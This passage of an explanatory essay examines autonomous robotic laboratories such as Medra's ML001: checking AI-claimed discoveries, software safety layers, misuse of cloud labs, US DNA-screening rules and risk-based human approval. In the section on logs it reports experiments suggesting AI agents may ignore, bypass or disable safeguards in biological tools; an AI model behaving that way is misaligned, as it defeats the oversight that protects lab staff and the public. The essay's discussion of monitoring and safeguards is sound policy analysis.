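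The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which records how a crystal scatters X-rays. Different crystals can scatter them in similar ways, so a pattern may fit more than one structure. In *Author Correction*, a notice published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty. People had rechecked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, finding the other four inconclusive, according to *Author correction*, Briefly's summary of the notice.

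The automated analysis was therefore right in most cases, but the claim that the materials were new was less well supported. The corrected paper describes them as new to the lab's prediction software, but not necessarily to science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers also removed a compound that had been in the software's training data. Repeating the experiments would have produced the same powder without exposing either problem, so someone had to check the literature and the training data. The AI Experimentalist also reviews the literature, so it could make the same kind of mistake about an antibody or an assay.

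A physical experiment has an advantage over a computer prediction because the measurement doesn't depend on how confident the AI is. But *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that a closed-loop system can report only what its sensors were built to detect. For example, a plate reader measures light, so someone still has to establish that the light indicates binding.

In their July 2026 roadmap for autonomous science, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider verification the main limit on the field. They found no confirmed case of an agent making a genuinely new discovery and validating it experimentally without people. Lee also argues that validation is the bottleneck, but uses the word to mean running the experiment that tests a prediction. The roadmap is also concerned with whether to believe the experiment. A laboratory with a hundred robot arms speeds up testing but could make checking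 harder by producing more results than people can examine.

### Spills, collisions and unsafe commands

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for making autonomous labs safer, describes a "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" between commands that a machine will accept and commands that are safe to carry out. For example, a heater will follow an instruction to warm a mixture even if the mixture gives off a toxic gas. An experienced chemist might notice the problem and turn off the heat, but there may be no chemist in the room at night.

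General knowledge about laboratories doesn't solve this. According to *Safe-SDL*, current AI models fail many questions on a test of laboratory safety. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of AI agents that operated an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip. Agents that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably use the instrument well. Newer models may do better at both, but a high exam score would still be weak evidence that a model can run a laboratory safely.

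Robots can also fail to detect an accident. The laser and force sensors on many lab robots don't detect small hazards such as a spill, a loose vial or a contaminated glove, according to *PREVENT* (2025). A robot may drop a vial, or pick up a rack with a vial out of place, and carry on. The mobile robot that bumped chairs at ML001 could spread a spill around the whole floor if nothing stopped it.

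The A-Lab stops work for many faults, such as a jammed rack or a spilled sample. A graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message and tries to fix the problem using the lab's cameras. Stopping is usually safest for the equipment, but it can ruin a biological experiment if it leaves cells outside their incubator until morning.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a layer of conventional software between the AI and the machines that enforces fixed limits, whatever the AI asks for. One of its methods, called a control barrier function, becomes stricter as the equipment gets closer to a limit. Suppose an incubator must never exceed 40 °C. The safety margin is h = 40 − T, where T is the current temperature, and the rule is:

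rate of warming ≤ γ × h

The constant γ sets how cautious the system is. If γ is 0.5 per minute and the temperature limit is 40 °C, an incubator at 37 °C has a margin of 3 degrees and may warm by at most 1.5 degrees a minute. The maximum falls to 0.5 at 39 °C and to zero at 40 °C. If the AI's command would warm the incubator by 2 degrees a minute at 37 °C, the software reduces the rate to 1.5, the smallest change that keeps the incubator safe.

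This works well for quantities that a sensor can measure and a machine can control. It would not protect against a bottle that holds a different liquid from the one on its label. In April, Medra's robots could not detect that mistake if both liquids were colourless. *Safe-SDL* also suggests treating each operation like a bank transaction, which either finishes or gets reversed. A robot can release an instrument it has reserved, but it can't unmix two liquids, so the checks have to happen before it mixes them.

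*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that laboratory accidents deserve more attention. Most policy work on AI and biology concerns deliberate misuse. Accidents are usually less serious, but they are frequent. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Robots could make each experiment safer by keeping people away from hazardous material, but a laboratory that ran four times as many experiments at half the accident rate would still have twice as many accidents.

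GovAI recommends containment standards for autonomous labs, with "stop conditions" that would halt an experiment until someone reviewed it. It also recommends a central register of accidents and near misses. A company that learns its robots miss a certain kind of spill currently has no obvious place to warn others.

### Misuse of a remote laboratory

A laboratory that takes requests in ordinary language lowers the skill needed to run an experiment. This appeals to honest customers, but it could also help an untrained person who wants to cause harm. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, separates this risk from a second one, that AI could help experts cause greater harm. Remote laboratories mainly affect the first risk, because they give untrained people access to equipment and do the physical work, as well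 as giving advice.

The research organisation RAND counted only 15 cloud-lab organisations worldwide, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The essay *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* warns that exaggerating the danger could alienate people whose help biosecurity depends on. It quotes a 2024 US policy that defines a cloud lab as a highly automated lab with varied equipment that runs protocols users send through software. ML001 appears to fit this definition, although Medra chose the participants in its closed beta. The risk would grow if Medra opened the service to everyone, because a company that picks a few universities and drug firms knows much more about its customers than one that accepts anyone who can pay.

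Policy proposals from 2025 and 2026 concentrate on four safeguards: customer checks, screening, logs and human approval.

Customer checks establish who is making a request and whether they have a legitimate reason. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier system modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. It argues that filters on an AI model's answers work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. GovAI would require people to show a biosafety certificate before using the AI models with the riskiest biological abilities. Customer checks also matter for export controls, which are difficult to apply to cloud labs, according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

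Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. A robotic laboratory would also need to screen protocols, and SIPRI's concern about remote users applies here too, since the provider may never meet the person who wrote them. The essay's definition covers laboratories with many kinds of equipment, so no single list of forbidden materials would be enough. The hackathon prototype in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) examines the whole workflow, on the grounds that reviewing single steps or reagents can miss the experiment's purpose.

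This would be awkward for Medra, because its customers own their sequences and targets and may not want the company to examine them. Medra and its customers might both accept an outside screener bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Logs record what each user and agent did. The Frontier Model Forum wants monitoring to cover an agent's whole series of actions, since the warning signs may not appear in any single request. For higher-risk work, it suggests extra authorisation and human review. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards built into individual biological tools. Medra's platform can switch between AI models, so it can't rely on any one model's safeguards. Checks would be more dependable in the harness and the software that controls the robots, because these stay the same when the model changes.

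### What US rules require

Screening of synthetic DNA in the United States was voluntary at first. Private groups developed the screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal funding.

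NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

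The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, and it covers the purchase of DNA rather than the experiments that people do with it. Medra might have to follow it for the DARPA project, if that award counts as life-science funding. A university customer with a federal grant would have to buy its DNA from a certified supplier before sending it to ML001. But the policy doesn't require a robotic laboratory to check its customers or screen their protocols.

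| Safeguard | Position in the United States, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers | Condition of federal life-science funding, being phased in; voluntary for others |
| Checks on a robotic lab's customers | Not part of the new policy |
| Screening of whole protocols | Not part of the new policy |
| Activity records | DNA suppliers must keep order records; no similar rule in the policy for robots' logs |
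| Human approval of experiments | Not part of the new policy; a condition of ARPA-H's IGoR programme |

Other rules still apply to some laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program, for instance, regulates who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether or not they receive federal money. A separate policy from July 2026 ends federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy mostly exempts purely computational work, but applies when a proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed. An AI that both plans and runs experiments could therefore move from exempt to covered work within one project.

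Biosecurity experts welcomed the DNA policy but doubted it goes far enough. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST has a lot to do quickly without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said some key wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. These comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

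Congress could extend the screening of DNA orders to every supplier. NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for this, lists two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Neither had become law by mid-November. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. These proposals concern DNA orders, so even if a new law passed, the company's own policies might still govern most of what a robotic laboratory does.

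### What Medra says about control

Medra promises that scientists control the research goals. This offers some protection against software that departs from its assigned task, but it wouldn't stop a customer from pursuing a harmful goal or the software from taking a bad step while working on a harmless project. Human approval could catch such a step, but Core Memory reports that the agent can also run without it.

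Neither Medra's release nor Core Memory's article mentions a biosafety policy, a containment level for ML001, or a procedure for checking customers and their protocols. Medra may have all of these, since companies often share such documents only with customers and inspectors. But a laboratory that wants remote work from governments and universities has good reason to publish at least an outline. The outline could cover which organisms the lab refuses to handle, who reviews unusual requests, and whether a customer can turn off human approval for any kind of experiment.

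### Traceability, simulation and formal verification

In a June 2026 request for information, DARPA asked what could go wrong in autonomous labs and which technologies could keep them safe and secure. Apadula and Levin list traceability, digital twins, simulation and formal verification among DARPA's examples.

Traceability means following a result back through every step that produced it. Medra's robot logs already provide part of this. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system called VERID that lines up each command with video of the robot and a history of each well. A scientist who doubts a reading can then see what happened to that well. To trace misuse, the record would also need to show who made and approved each request. Traceability can deter people and support an investigation, but it can't stop a spill.

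A digital twin is a simulation that stays matched to the real laboratory, including where each plate is and how full each tube should be. VERID uses one to check plans before they run, and rejects any that would overfill a container, make robots collide or combine incompatible chemicals. Medra already simulates new set-ups, so it could add similar limits.

But passing a simulation doesn't prove that a plan is safe. If 1,000 varied simulated runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate could be as high as 0.3% per run, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, a lab doing 100 runs a day would have about two collisions a week.

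Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system obeys a rule in every situation its model covers. Engineers might prove, for example, that two robot arms can never reach into the same centrifuge at once, or that no run can start without a recorded approval. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than any number of simulated runs, but only if the model matches the laboratory. The guarantee no longer holds if someone has moved the centrifuge by ten centimetres or put the wrong liquid in a bottle. Formal verification is more useful for preventing accidents than for catching artefacts, because nobody can write a precise rule for what counts as a real discovery.

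### Should a person approve every step?

The argument for human approval is that people catch errors software misses, such as the delay that would have spoiled the AutoLabs samples. Most organisations that use AI agents seem to agree. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of agents in everyday use across many kinds of work, which found that most agents run only a handful of steps before a person intervenes. The teams in that study named reliability as their biggest obstacle.

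The argument against requiring a scientist's approval is that waiting for people takes away much of the speed a closed loop is supposed to provide. Suppose each round of an assay takes four hours. Software that runs day and night can complete 42 rounds a week. If a scientist has to approve each round between nine and five on weekdays, the robots can start rounds at nine, one and five, for a total of 15 a week. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that researchers lose interest in an idea if they have to wait months for an answer, and ask different questions when answers come quickly.

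Requiring a person to approve each round slows some experiments more than others. If each round takes 24 hours, a scientist who approves the next one every weekday morning still gets five rounds a week instead of seven. Many cell experiments take days, so waiting an hour for a person to read the plan would hardly matter.

Someone who has to approve a hundred small changes a day will probably stop reading them closely, and even the AutoLabs expert missed some errors. A customer's own scientist can spot a poor choice of concentration, but Medra or somebody independent would have to do the review to guard against misuse by that customer.

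It would be better to make approval depend on the risk, as the Frontier Model Forum and GovAI both suggest in different ways. Medra could let the software change a mixing time within fixed limits and keep running overnight. A person would have to approve the use of a new organism, an unfamiliar reagent or the last of a scarce sample. A person would also check any claim that a result is new, which wouldn't slow the loop because the robots would already have finished.
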